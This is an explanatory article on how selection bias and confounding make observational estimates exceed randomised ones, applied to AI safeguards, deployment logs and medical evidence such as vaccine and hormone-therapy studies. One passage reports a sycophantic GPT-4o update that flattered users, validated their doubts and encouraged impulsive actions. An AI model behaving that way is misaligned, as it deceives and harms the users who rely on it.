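# Why observational estimates of safety interventions can exceed randomised results, and whether AI deployment logs share the problem

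## What an effect is, and why random assignment matters

Safety interventions are measures meant to reduce harm, such as smoke alarms, vaccines and, in software, content filters and warnings. People who use one often come to less harm than people who don't. Anyone deciding whether to pay for an intervention, extend it or make it compulsory needs to know how much of that difference it caused. This is hard to measure because the two groups tend to differ in other ways too.

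Researchers estimate the effect of a safety intervention in two broad ways. An observational estimate compares people who had the intervention with people who did not, using data in which nobody assigned it at random. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the intervention. For some measures, such as free smoke alarms, researchers have done both, and the results do not always agree. AI developers hold very large records of how people use their systems, but an estimate of a safeguard's effect taken directly from those records would usually be observational. Few AI safeguards have estimates of both kinds, so the first step is to define exactly what an analyst would be estimating.

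### Two outcomes, only one of them seen

A chatbot might offer an optional safeguard, such as a filter that holds back dangerous advice. For one user, Y(1) is the outcome she would have over the next month with the safeguard on, and Y(0) is the outcome she would have with it off. Each is 1 if an incident occurs and 0 if not. The effect of the safeguard on her is the difference between the two. Statisticians call the pair potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended it to observational studies.

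She lives through only one of the two months, so nobody can compute her individual effect. The average effect over many people is easier to estimate, but it can be zero even when the treatment affects individuals. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate this with an invented family of 20 heart patients. Ten would die if all 20 received a transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero, although the transplant would kill six and save six. If 13 of them receive transplants and seven of those die, while three of the other seven die, the death rate is 54% among the treated and 43% among the untreated. Comparing those rates would wrongly suggest that transplants increase deaths on average. We would expect such a gap if the sicker patients were the ones who received transplants.

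Two averages matter for safeguards. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all users, and the effect on adopters is the same mean over only those who chose the safeguard. The two can differ, and they serve different decisions. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) measured the effect of one Windows feature both by experiment and from voluntary take-up. Young and Dillon recommend the average effect to anyone considering a universal policy. The effect on adopters is the better guide if the people who have the feature now resemble those who are ever likely to have it.

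How large an effect looks also depends on whether it is reported as a relative or an absolute change. A safeguard that lowers a risk from 3 in a million to 1 in a million has a relative effect of two-thirds and an absolute effect of two incidents prevented per million users.

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it tries to estimate, including the people, comparison, outcome and time period involved. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, suggest defining it by imagining the randomised trial that would answer the question, even if nobody could run it. For a chatbot filter, this means deciding, for example, whether to compare "filter on" with no protection at all or with last year's filter. A company that rewrites the filter's rules halfway through the month has also tested two safeguards under one name.

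### The observed difference, taken apart

Write D = 1 for a user who adopts the safeguard and D = 0 for one who does not, and E( ) for an average. An analyst with observational data can compute

E(Y | D = 1) − E(Y | D = 0),

the incident rate among adopters minus the rate among everyone else. Adopters had the safeguard on, so their observed outcomes are their Y(1). Non-adopters had it off, so theirs are Y(0). The observed difference is therefore

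E(Y(1) | D = 1) − E(Y(0) | D = 0).

This subtraction mixes two changes, since both the safeguard and the people differ between the two terms. To separate them, subtract and then add back one more quantity, E(Y(0) | D = 1), which is the incident rate adopters would have had without the safeguard. Nobody can observe it, but it is a perfectly definite number. Rearranging gives

observed difference = E(Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1) + { E(Y(0) | D = 1) − E(Y(0) | D = 0) }.

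The first term on the right is the effect on adopters. The term in braces is selection bias: the difference in outcome that adopters and non-adopters would have shown with no intervention. No assumption about behaviour went into the derivation, so the identity holds in any dataset, whatever the intervention. (Medical writers often use "selection bias" for something else. Bashir and colleagues, for instance, reserve it for distortion that arises when a study recruits its participants non-randomly.)

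Angrist and Pischke, in *The Experimental Ideal*, apply the identity to hospitals. In a 2005 American survey, 7,774 people who had spent a night in hospital during the past year rated their health at 2.79 on average, on a scale from 1 for excellent to 5 for poor. The average was 2.07 among the 90,049 people who had not. People who go to hospital are mostly in worse health to begin with, and this selection bias may be large enough to hide a real benefit and make hospitals look harmful. But if careful people are the ones who switch on an optional safeguard, selection bias has the same sign as the benefit and makes it look larger.

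### A worked example

Suppose a service with 100,000 users offers an optional safeguard that cuts any user's risk of an incident by 20%. Without it, the 20,000 cautious users would have 1 incident per 1,000 people each month, and the other 80,000 would have 5 per 1,000. Sixty percent of the cautious users switch the safeguard on, compared with 10% of the others. These figures are invented but not extreme.

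| | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious users | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Other users | 8,000 | 72,000 |
| Expected incidents if nobody had the safeguard | 52 (2.6 per 1,000) | 368 (4.6 per 1,000) |
| Expected incidents as things are | 41.6 (2.08 per 1,000) | 368 (4.6 per 1,000) |

An analyst who sees only the bottom row finds 2.08 incidents per 1,000 among adopters and 4.6 among non-adopters, an apparent cut of 55%, when the true cut is 20%. The identity splits the observed difference of −2.52 per 1,000 into an effect on adopters of −0.52 and selection bias of −2.0. Selection bias therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the apparent benefit. Adopters would have had 43% fewer incidents than non-adopters even if the safeguard had done nothing.

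Suppose the company, encouraged by the 55% estimate, switches the safeguard on for the remaining 80,000 users. It would expect to prevent about 202 of their 368 monthly incidents, but would actually prevent about 74.

Caution is a confounder here because it influences both who gets the intervention and the outcome. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) describes confounders as "common causes" of the two. If the company knew which users were cautious, it could compare users within each group. It would find that the intervention cut incidents by 20% in both, from 1 per 1,000 to 0.8 among the cautious and from 5 to 4 among the rest. This adjustment works to the extent that the data record the relevant differences between people. A usage log records the setting a user chose but is unlikely to record how careful that user is, and proxies such as account age or past reports will capture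 only part of it.

### What random assignment changes

Suppose the company instead tosses a coin for each of the 100,000 users, regardless of their preferences, and switches the safeguard on for heads and leaves it off for tails. The result of the toss is unrelated to caution or anything else about the user, so without the safeguard the two groups would, on average, have the same incident rate. In symbols, E(Y(0) | D = 1) equals E(Y(0) | D = 0), and the selection term in the identity is zero. The same reasoning applies to Y(1), so the effect on those who received the safeguard is also the average effect for everyone. With 50,000 people in each group, the company should expect 210 incidents without the safeguard and 168 with it, a cut of 20%.

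Randomisation does this even when researchers don't know what the confounders are. This is Bashir and colleagues' main argument for trials, since for most questions researchers cannot list all the relevant differences between people, let alone measure them.

The guarantee holds only on average. A single trial can draw an unlucky split, and when incidents are this rare, chance affects the result considerably. About 95 in every 100 trials of this size would give an estimated cut between 2% and 35%. With a million users, the range would narrow to roughly 15% to 25%. Collecting more data for the observational comparison would make the company more certain of 55% without correcting the error.

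The assignment must also be random in practice, and software can fail at this without anyone noticing. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, reported that randomisation may have been faulty in 7,004 of the headline experiments in a public archive from the media site Upworthy, 22% of the total. They think a caching fault probably stopped the website from assigning headlines to viewers at random. One sign was that competing headlines had received unequal numbers of views. Large technology companies routinely check for this. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, describe a test designed for an even split that ended with 821,588 users in one group and 815,482 in the other. The difference is under 1%, but chance would produce one that large only about twice in a million tests, so the testing system would declare the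 result invalid.

People may also decline the intervention they are randomly assigned. Suppose the company offers the safeguard to a random half of its users, makes it unavailable to the others, and sees the same take-up as before. Incidents in the half that received the offer fall from 4.2 per 1,000 to about 4.1, a cut of 2.5%. That figure is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned to an intervention, whether or not the person uses it. It is small because only a fifth of users accept, and most of those were at low risk anyway. It still correctly measures what making the offer achieves. Comparing those who accepted with everyone else would bring back selection bias. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the same warning about any trial whose participants do not follow the protocol.

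Finally, the arithmetic is valid only if one person's safeguard does not alter another person's outcome. Hernán and Robins note that this condition often fails for contagious disease, where one person's treatment can affect another's infection. It can fail for AI systems too. A filter that stops one user from writing a convincing scam protects the people who would have received it. If some of those people are in the group without the filter, the gap between the groups understates the filter's effect.

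### Logs, incident records and two kinds of controlled test

Observational estimates of AI safeguards use deployment logs and incident records. A deployment log records real use of an AI system, such as prompts, responses, filter decisions and settings. An incident record is a report of harm or near-harm involving an AI system, kept by a company, a regulator or a public database. To calculate a rate like 2.08 per 1,000, researchers need the incident records to count incidents and the logs to count the people who could have had one, split by whether they had the safeguard.

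Neither source involves random assignment. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that logged data from large language models come from past system configurations and deployment policies, with choices that depended on the circumstances. Their example is a router, software that sends each query to one of several models. If it sends the harder queries to the larger model, a plain comparison of logged results can make the larger model look worse. The identity applies to queries as it does to people, and the selection term is the difference in how the two sets of queries would have fared with the same model.

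Developers run trials on a scale that medicine rarely matches. An A/B test is a randomised trial in a live software product, which assigns each user at random to version A or version B and records what follows. Kohavi and colleagues trace the method to the same early twentieth-century statistics that produced the medical trial. By 2020, they report, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were running more than 20,000 controlled experiments a year, many of them on over a million users each. About two-thirds of the promising ideas tested this way failed to improve the measure they were meant to change, which is a good reason not to assume a safeguard works just because it sounds plausible. However, the final result usually rests on only one or two weeks of data, so it won't include harms that take months to appear.

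Reports of AI safety work also describe offline evaluations, which test a model on a fixed set of prompts outside live use, as controlled tests. An engineer might give a model the same 1,000 dangerous requests with and without a filter, and count the harmful answers. This improves on a trial in one respect, because a prompt, unlike a person, can go through both conditions. The engineer therefore sees both potential outcomes, and selection bias between the two arms cannot arise. But the test measures only the model's responses, with no user there to act on them, rephrase the request or take it to another service. A filter that blocks 90% of harmful answers in the test could therefore reduce incidents among users by far less.

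OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a failed ChatGPT update, treats offline evaluations and A/B tests as separate checks before a launch. In April 2025 the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and it began withdrawing the update within days. The offline evaluations had generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on release tracked sycophancy. The A/B test had also looked good, because the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Random assignment removes selection bias from the outcomes a test records, so there is no particular reason to doubt that these users preferred the update. But the test recorded approval and patterns of use, through signals such as thumbs-up ratings, and did not record the harm. OpenAI concluded that those signals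 could not show the sycophancy in enough detail.

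## How far observational and randomised results differ in medicine

The invented chatbot service had an estimated cut of 55% and a true cut of 20%. This example shows that a large gap is possible, but not how often one occurs. Medicine has better evidence on how often, because researchers have run both randomised trials and observational studies of hundreds of treatments. Several teams have collected these pairs and measured how much the results differ.

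### One number for two results

Medical studies of yes-or-no outcomes often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not, so 200 deaths among 1,000 people give odds of 200/800, or 0.25. The odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the untreated group. For a bad outcome, an odds ratio below 1 means the treated people fared better. When events are rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two risks.

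The chatbot's observational comparison found 2.08 incidents per 1,000 adopters against 4.6 per 1,000 non-adopters, an odds ratio of 0.45. The coin-toss trial found 168 incidents against 210 in groups of equal size, an odds ratio of 0.80. The ratio of these odds ratios is about 1.8 if the trial's is divided by the observational one, and about 0.56 if the division is reversed. To interpret a ratio above 1, a reader needs to know which design is the denominator (the reference) and whether the outcome is good or bad, and reviewers have chosen differently on both.

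### The average gap is small

The broadest comparison comes from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024) gathered 47 reviews that each compared randomised trials with observational studies of the same health questions. The reviews covered 2,869 trials and 3,924 observational studies, and the team could pool results from 34 of the reviews. Toews and colleagues recoded every outcome as a bad one and divided the trial result by the observational result, so for a treatment that helps, a figure above 1 means that the observational studies showed the larger benefit.

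The pooled ratio was 1.08, with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 1.15. In 23 of the 34 reviews, the two designs agreed on average. If observational studies found that a treatment cut the odds of death by 25%, this ratio would imply a 19% cut in trials. That overstatement is much smaller than 55% against 20%.

Toews and colleagues warn that the ratio cannot show whether a treatment works. A ratio of 1.08 could also come from observational studies that found no effect and trials that found slight harm. They rate the certainty of their result as low. Only 11 of the 47 reviews met their main criteria for a low risk of bias, and the results varied between reviews much more than chance would explain. The average also depended on the method, falling to 1.05, with an interval that started at 1.00, when they did not recode good outcomes as bad ones.

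Some of the 34 reviews covered observational studies that used propensity scores. This method estimates, from recorded characteristics, how likely each person was to receive the treatment, and compares people with similar scores. The ratio was 1.00 (0.86 to 1.17) in the seven reviews of these studies and 1.07 (1.03 to 1.11) in the 11 reviews of studies that did not use propensity scores. We would expect this pattern if confounding caused part of the gap, but the intervals overlap too much to tell whether it did.

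*Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* (Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) looked only at drugs. It used 346 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones), each of which included at least one trial and at least one non-randomised study. It divided the non-randomised estimates by the trial estimates, so here a ratio *below* 1 means that the non-randomised studies showed the larger benefit. The average ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.02. This is in the same direction as the Cochrane result, but it is also compatible with no difference.

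Surprisingly, the subgroup of non-randomised studies that looked most like trials overstated benefits the most. In these experiments, investigators controlled the conditions but let patients or doctors choose who got the drug, or used some other non-random rule. The ratio was 0.81 (0.68 to 0.97), a clear overstatement, compared with 0.98 (0.87 to 1.06) for purely observational studies. A software company that picks the customers for a pilot by hand is running this kind of non-randomised experiment.

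In nutrition, observational and randomised results have been similar on average, even though people who eat differently tend to live differently in other ways. *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (2025) matched 64 trials to cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, on closely similar questions. For the 54 pairs with a yes-or-no outcome, the average ratio was 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10). This agreement is surprising because nearly half of the cohort studies had a high risk of bias, mainly because they had not controlled adequately for important confounders. An earlier comparison by Schwingshackl and colleagues, described by Toews and colleagues, found a ratio of 1.09 across 97 pairs. The gap seemed to shrink where people in both kinds of study had consumed similar things.

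All three results in the last column of this table are ratios of the trial estimate to the observational estimate, so a figure above 1 means the observational studies showed a larger benefit.

| Comparison | Published ratio (95% interval) | Calculated as | With trials on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toews and colleagues, all of health care | 1.08 (1.01 to 1.15) | trial ÷ observational | 1.08 (1.01 to 1.15) |
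| Salcher-Konrad and colleagues, drugs | 0.95 (0.89 to 1.02) | non-randomised ÷ trial | 1.05 (0.98 to 1.12) |
| *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) | same figures either way up | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) |

### What an average near one can hide

An average can hide large errors in observational studies when the errors run in opposite directions. If the studies make one drug look twice as good as it is and another half as good, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average exactly 1 on the logarithmic scale that these reviews use. Differences of this size are common. Salcher-Konrad and colleagues compared non-randomised studies with trials on 346 questions and found that one design gave an odds ratio at least twice as favourable as the other for 35% of them. The non-randomised studies gave the much more favourable result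 for 18.8% of all questions, and the trials did for 16.2%.

Part of this is noise, since the typical question had only three trials and two non-randomised studies. A stricter test counts only the gaps larger than chance would usually produce. There were 54 of these (15.6%), with the non-randomised studies more favourable in 30 and the trials in 24. Chance alone would have produced around 17, because the test flags about 5% of questions even when there is no real difference.

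Salcher-Konrad and colleagues also estimated that the underlying gaps vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.26 on the logarithmic scale. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the ratio for 95% of questions would lie between about 0.57 and 1.58. The average error of 5% is therefore a poor guide to the next drug, for which the non-randomised odds ratio could easily be 40% lower or 50% higher than the trials'. The Cochrane review has a similar result, with a range of 0.81 to 1.44 for future comparisons. Gaps varied much less when the outcome was death (0.11) than for other objective outcomes (0.34), perhaps because deaths are hard to miss or misclassify.

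The two designs led to different statistical conclusions about a drug in 130 of the questions (37.6%). In 69 of these, non-randomised studies showed a clear benefit and the trials were inconclusive. In 33, the trials showed the benefit and the non-randomised studies were inconclusive. The designs contradicted each other in only four. The count doesn't account for sample size, and a small trial of a drug that works can easily be inconclusive, so 37.6% should not be read as the share of observational findings that are false.

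Agreement can mislead for the same reason. In the 28 reviews where Toews and colleagues could compare the two results directly, the intervals always overlapped, but in ten the estimates probably pointed in opposite directions. The trials gave a statistically clear effect in only seven of the 28, and the intervals around two imprecise estimates will usually overlap.

Famous reversals, such as hormone therapy after the menopause or the very large fall in deaths once credited to influenza vaccine, cannot show how often observational and randomised results clash, because people retell these cases precisely because the results clashed. Toews and colleagues left out reviews that had not searched for studies systematically, partly because striking examples would have biased their sample. Even if the average gap is small, there will be plenty of such examples. With the spread that Salcher-Konrad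 and colleagues estimated, about one drug question in eight would have a non-randomised odds ratio at least 30% below the trials'.

The averages could also be too reassuring. Salcher-Konrad and colleagues included only questions where earlier reviewers had pooled both designs, and reviewers may have kept the designs separate when their results conflicted. People are also more likely to act on a treatment because it looked good in early data, which favours estimates that are too high. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, cite a study by Hemkens and colleagues of observational results published before the matching trials. Across 16 comparisons, the ratio for deaths was 1.31 (1.03 to 1.65), and the observational studies had overstated the benefit. In 146 questions where a non-randomised study came first, Salcher-Konrad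 and colleagues found a ratio of 0.95 (0.83 to 1.08), no worse than in their full sample. The larger sample deserves more weight on drugs in general, but Hemkens and colleagues studied routinely collected health data, which resemble a deployment log more closely than data from a purpose-built study do.

### When the two studies ask different questions

A trial and an observational study can disagree because of confounding, or because they estimate different quantities, in which case both may be right. Better adjustment for confounders can reduce the first kind of disagreement but not the second.

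An observational study may cover a different population from the trial it is compared with. Wang and colleagues describe two attempts to reproduce trial results with records from American military veterans and the Medicare insurance programme. The people in the records were 98.8% male, against 66% in the trial, and the results differed by more than chance would explain. The outcome may differ too. One study counted deaths at 25 days where the trial had counted them at 30, and it was the clearest outlier in Wang and colleagues' collection. The comparator is often a problem because nobody in ordinary care receives a placebo, so analysts have to use people on some other drug. The dose people actually take is often a problem too, because trial staff encourage participants to keep taking a drug, while ordinary patients often stop early. A drug that works slowly will then look weaker in the records.

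A project called RCT-DUPLICATE lets us see how much these differences matter. Its researchers used American insurance claims to imitate 32 published trials, an approach known as target trial emulation. They matched each trial's eligibility rules, treatments and outcome as closely as the claims allowed. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the imitations' results and the trials' across all 32 pairs, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.93 in the 16 pairs where the imitation was close.

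Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, set out what "close" meant. The comparator and the outcome both had to match at least moderately well, and one of them had to match well. The trial also had to be free of four features that claims data cannot reproduce:

- treatment that began in hospital, which the claims do not record
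- a trial period before randomisation that kept only people who responded to one of the treatments
- a rule that participants stop an existing medicine on entering the trial
- an effect that takes a long time to appear

The rule about stopping medicines can change the estimand without anyone noticing. If participants stop their usual drug on the day of randomisation, the trial measures the new drug's effect combined with the effect of withdrawing the old one. Patients in ordinary care seldom switch this way, so the claims data do not combine the two effects.

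Heyard and colleagues then used 29 of the pairs to test how much of the disagreement these features could explain. The average difference was almost zero, but the individual differences were 1.9 times as widely scattered as chance alone would make them. Accounting for hospital starts, stopped medicines and delayed effects reduced that figure to 1.0, the level expected by chance. Heyard and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They searched 1,024 possible models with only 29 data points, and such a search can find a good fit by luck. The project team had also defined a "close" imitation retrospectively.

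The same pattern appears in a wider set of studies. Wang and colleagues collected 106 pairs of trials and observational imitations, 29 of them from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between trial and imitation results was 0.58 across all pairs and 0.83 in the 62 pairs where the imitation closely matched the trial. The results differed by no more than chance would allow in 79% of all pairs and 87% of the close ones. On average the imitations showed no bias, with a ratio of imitation to trial estimates of 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03).

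For the 50 pairs that used insurance claims, the ratio was 0.89 (0.81 to 0.98). Wang and colleagues describe this as underestimating the treatment effect. But by their own definition, a ratio below 1 means the odds of the bad outcome were lower in the imitation than in the trial, which overstates the effect of a protective drug.

These imitations succeed partly because they avoid mistakes about time. A person has to survive long enough to start a treatment, and an analyst who counts the waiting period as treated time credits the treatment with survival it did not cause. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Wang and colleagues cite a Swedish registry study that imitated a trial of when to start dialysis. The imitation found a death rate 3% to 4% lower in one group than the other, which was consistent with the trial. Conventional analyses with biases of this kind reversed the result.

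This evidence is a poor guide to what an AI developer could expect from its logs, partly because every imitation in the collection was done after the results of its trial were reported, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration. Researchers who know the trial's result may make choices that bring their estimate closer to it, and may not publish the attempts that fail. Agreement would probably be lower if researchers had no trial result to aim for.

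Second, in most of the pairs, both groups were taking an active drug. People who start one of two drugs for the same illness have all seen a doctor and accepted treatment, which makes them similar in some ways even if those similarities aren't recorded. A comparison of users who switched a filter on with users who left it off lacks this advantage.

### Being offered a measure and using it

In NordICC, a trial of bowel cancer screening, many people who were offered screening did not have it. Researchers drew people aged 55 to 64 from population registers and randomly invited one in three to a single colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The rest received usual care. The results cover 84,585 people in Poland, Norway and Sweden.

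Only 42% of those invited had a colonoscopy. *What is confirmed in colorectal cancer screening?* reports that after ten years, 0.98% of the invited group had developed bowel cancer, against 1.2% of the usual-care group. This 18% relative reduction is the intention-to-treat effect, which includes the 58% who never came. The researchers also did a per-protocol analysis, which estimates the effect of following the plan, in this case having the colonoscopy. *When gold standards are not so golden* reports that effect as a 31% reduction.

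A health ministry considering whether to send invitations needs the 18% reduction among everyone invited, while someone deciding whether to accept one will care more about the 31% reduction among those screened. But attendance was not randomised, so the 31% depends on adjusting for differences between those who came and those who did not. If the invitation did nothing for people who stayed away, and those who attended had the same underlying risk as everyone else, an 18% reduction overall would imply a reduction of about 43% among those screened. The gap between 43% and 31% could be due to chance, or people at higher risk may have been more likely to attend.

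*Choosing a sensible contrast makes “prevalence bias” irrelevant in screening colonoscopy trials* points out that earlier observational studies had suggested larger benefits than the trial's 18%. An observational study that compares people who had a colonoscopy with people who did not estimates the effect of having one, so the fairer comparison is with the 31%. Confounding can account only for the gap between the observational estimate and that 31%.

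Researchers have also argued over which cancers to count. Of the 102 cancers found among screened participants within ten years, 62 were already present at the colonoscopy, too late for it to prevent them. Brenner and colleagues consider this a bias in the trial. They calculated that even if screening had prevented every later cancer, the risk in the invited group would still have been about 70% of the risk under usual care. On that view, the observed figure of 82% understates how well colonoscopy prevents new cancers. Whether this is a bias depends on what the trial is meant to estimate. A ministry deciding whether to invite people to screening should count the existing cancers, because it cannot restrict invitations to people without undetected cancer. A scientist who wants to know how well colonoscopy prevents new cancers would leave them out.

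The length of follow-up also affects the result. *Effects of Screening Colonoscopy on Colorectal Cancer Mortality* argues that ten years was too short to see the full effect on deaths. Deaths from bowel cancer were 10% lower in the invited group, a difference that chance could explain, and some doctors took this as a sign that colonoscopy does little. The modelling study by van den Berg, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2023), *NordICC Trial Results in Line With Expected Colorectal Cancer Mortality Reduction*, concluded that the trial's result was about what one should have expected.

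Attendance ranged from 33% in Poland to 61% in Norway, according to *Looking at randomized trials with the critical eyes of epidemiologists*. If the examination were equally effective in both countries, an invitation would have prevented almost twice as large a share of cancers in Norway as in Poland. A ministry that applied the trial's 18% reduction to a country where 80% of people attend would underestimate its programme's benefit, even though the trial had correctly measured the effect of its own invitations.

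## People who choose protection differ from those who do not

People who take up a safety intervention are often already at lower risk than those who do not. They may be fitter, better off or more careful. Comparing users with non-users then overstates the intervention's benefit, because part of the difference in outcomes comes from the users' lower initial risk. Epidemiologists call this the healthy-user effect.

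Ratios make its size easy to follow. If an analyst divides the incident rate among users by the rate among non-users, then

apparent ratio = true ratio × baseline ratio.

The true ratio is the users' risk with the intervention divided by what their risk would have been without it. The baseline ratio is the users' risk without the intervention divided by the non-users' risk. The observed ratio is the product of the two, which is the identity for selection bias with division in place of subtraction. In the chatbot example, the true ratio was 0.80 and the baseline ratio was 2.6/4.6, or 0.57. Their product was 0.45, so a 20% cut in risk looked like a 55% cut.

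Researchers cannot normally observe the baseline ratio. But sometimes they know that the true ratio must be 1, because the pill is a placebo or the disease has not arrived yet. The observed ratio between users and non-users is then the baseline ratio.

### Men who took their placebo

The Coronary Drug Project tested several drugs in 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack. After five years, 20.0% of the men assigned to clofibrate, one of the drugs, had died, compared with 20.9% of those assigned to a placebo. But about a third of the men in both groups had taken less than 80% of their pills, according to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*. The investigators wondered whether this had hidden a benefit for men who took clofibrate as intended.

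A 1980 analysis of the Coronary Drug Project, a trial that compared clofibrate with placebo, found that men who took their pills survived better than men who did not, even in the placebo group. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, give the placebo group's gap in five-year survival as 10.9 percentage points, about twelve times the difference between clofibrate and placebo. Unless a placebo can prevent death, the whole gap came from differences between the men. Crediting an intervention with the lower risk of people who stick to it is called adherence bias.

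The 1980 analysis adjusted for many recorded characteristics and the gap remained. Some researchers concluded that no adjustment could make the men who took their pills comparable to those who did not. Murray and Hernán disagree. They adjusted for 39 characteristics recorded at the start, including smoking, blood pressure and electrocardiogram findings, and for later measurements of most of them, taken at visits every four months. The later measurements matter because a man whose health is failing may stop taking his pills, in which case his poor adherence is a sign of the illness that kills him.

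In their main analysis, the gap was 9.6 points before adjustment, 1.5 after adjustment for the starting characteristics, and 0.01 after adjustment for the later readings as well. The 95% interval for the last figure is −12.2 to 13.2, so that result alone does not rule out a gap as large as the original. Their simpler 2016 analysis of the same men is stronger evidence, with a remaining gap of 2.5 points and an interval of −2.1 to 7.0. Differences in health that the trial's doctors had measured therefore explain most of the 10.9-point gap.

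Before the trial, all these men had also passed a two-month test in which they had to take at least 80% of their placebo doses. The test excluded the least reliable men, so the gap might have been wider without it.

Other trials have also found better outcomes among people who took their placebo faithfully. In an analysis described in *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes*, women who took less than 80% of their placebo pills had twice the rate of hip fracture and 1.56 times the death rate of the rest. Another study found that people who took a placebo faithfully had fewer road and workplace accidents. Heart or bone disease does not explain the difference in accidents, so adherence probably also reflects carefulness or easier circumstances. However, studies found no link between adherence and fractures of the wrist or spine.

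### Fewer deaths before the influenza season

Observational studies of influenza vaccine in older people have found about 50% fewer deaths among the vaccinated. The systematic review *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* explains that influenza accounts for less than 10% of deaths in this age group, so even a perfect vaccine could not prevent half of them.

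Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, looked for the source of the excess. They followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years and compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people before, during and after each influenza season. A relative risk below 1 means vaccinated people had a lower risk than unvaccinated people.

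| Period | Relative risk of death (95% interval) | Relative risk of hospital admission for pneumonia or influenza (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the season | 0.39 (0.33 to 0.47) | 0.72 (0.59 to 0.89) |
| During the season | 0.56 (0.52 to 0.61) | 0.82 (0.75 to 0.89) |
| After the season | 0.74 (0.67 to 0.80) | 0.95 (0.85 to 1.07) |

The largest apparent benefit came before the influenza season, when there was almost no influenza to prevent. If the vaccine were preventing influenza deaths, the benefit would be largest during the season. The true ratio in the weeks before the season should be close to 1, which makes the baseline ratio about 0.39. This means that people who chose vaccination would have died at well under half the rate of those who did not, even without the vaccine.

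The difference shrinks over the following months, probably because some of the people who missed vaccination were already close to death, and after they die the remaining unvaccinated people are more like the vaccinated. The figure for the season itself falls almost exactly midway between the other two, as expected if a fading difference between the groups produced all three. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the bias was large enough to account for the whole apparent benefit. The vaccine could still have prevented some deaths, but too few to detect with a bias this large. Comparing different times of year shows the bias but, unlike a trial, does not measure the vaccine's true effect.

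When Jackson and colleagues adjusted for the illnesses in people's medical records, the bias grew, and the vaccine appeared even more protective in all three periods. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* reports the same pattern among about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, where both ordinary adjustment and propensity scores raised the estimates.

Adjusting for diagnosed illness can move an estimate further from the truth when two biases act in opposite directions. Suppose a vaccine does nothing, so the true ratio of death rates is 1. The people who get it have more diagnosed illness, which raises their death rate by 30%, but they are also less frail in unrecorded ways, which halves it. The apparent ratio is 1.3 × 0.5, or 0.65. Adjusting for diagnosed illness removes the 1.3 and leaves 0.5, which is further from 1. The systematic review fits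 this account. In most of the studies it covered, baseline differences between the vaccinated and unvaccinated suggested that sicker people were more likely to get the vaccine. Adjustment corrected for this at least partly, yet nearly half the studies still found significant protection outside the influenza season.

Later estimates have been smaller. *Enhanced Estimates of the Influenza Vaccination Effect in Preventing Mortality*, a study of older people in the Spanish region of Navarra, found 16% fewer deaths among the vaccinated, or one death prevented for every 328 people vaccinated. That is much closer to the 10% of deaths that influenza could account for, though still above it. Influenza's share of deaths varies from year to year, so the excess is not necessarily bias.

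### Hormone therapy and the women who had already started

Observational studies once suggested that hormone therapy after the menopause reduced coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%, according to *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*. One of the most influential, the Nurses' Health Study, surveyed American nurses every two years. Among 70,533 postmenopausal women, current users of hormones had a 39% lower risk of a major coronary event than women who had never used them, after adjustment for known cardiovascular risk factors.

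The Women's Health Initiative then ran a trial that randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to estrogen plus progestin or a placebo. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports a hazard ratio for coronary heart disease of 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63), meaning that women on hormones developed the disease at a 29% higher rate than women on placebo. This amounted to seven extra cases for every 10,000 women treated for a year. The trial's monitoring board recommended stopping early, after an average of 5.2 years, because breast cancer had passed a preset limit and the overall harms appeared to exceed the benefits.

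The healthy-user effect was an obvious possible explanation. Women who went on to take hormones already tended to be slimmer and better off than other women, with lower blood pressure. Cauley, Seeley and colleagues, in *Estrogen replacement therapy and mortality among older women*, discuss the possibility that women with healthier lifestyles were more likely to receive estrogen. In their study of 9,704 women, current users had a lower death rate even after adjustment for many such differences. This could reflect a real benefit or unmeasured differences.

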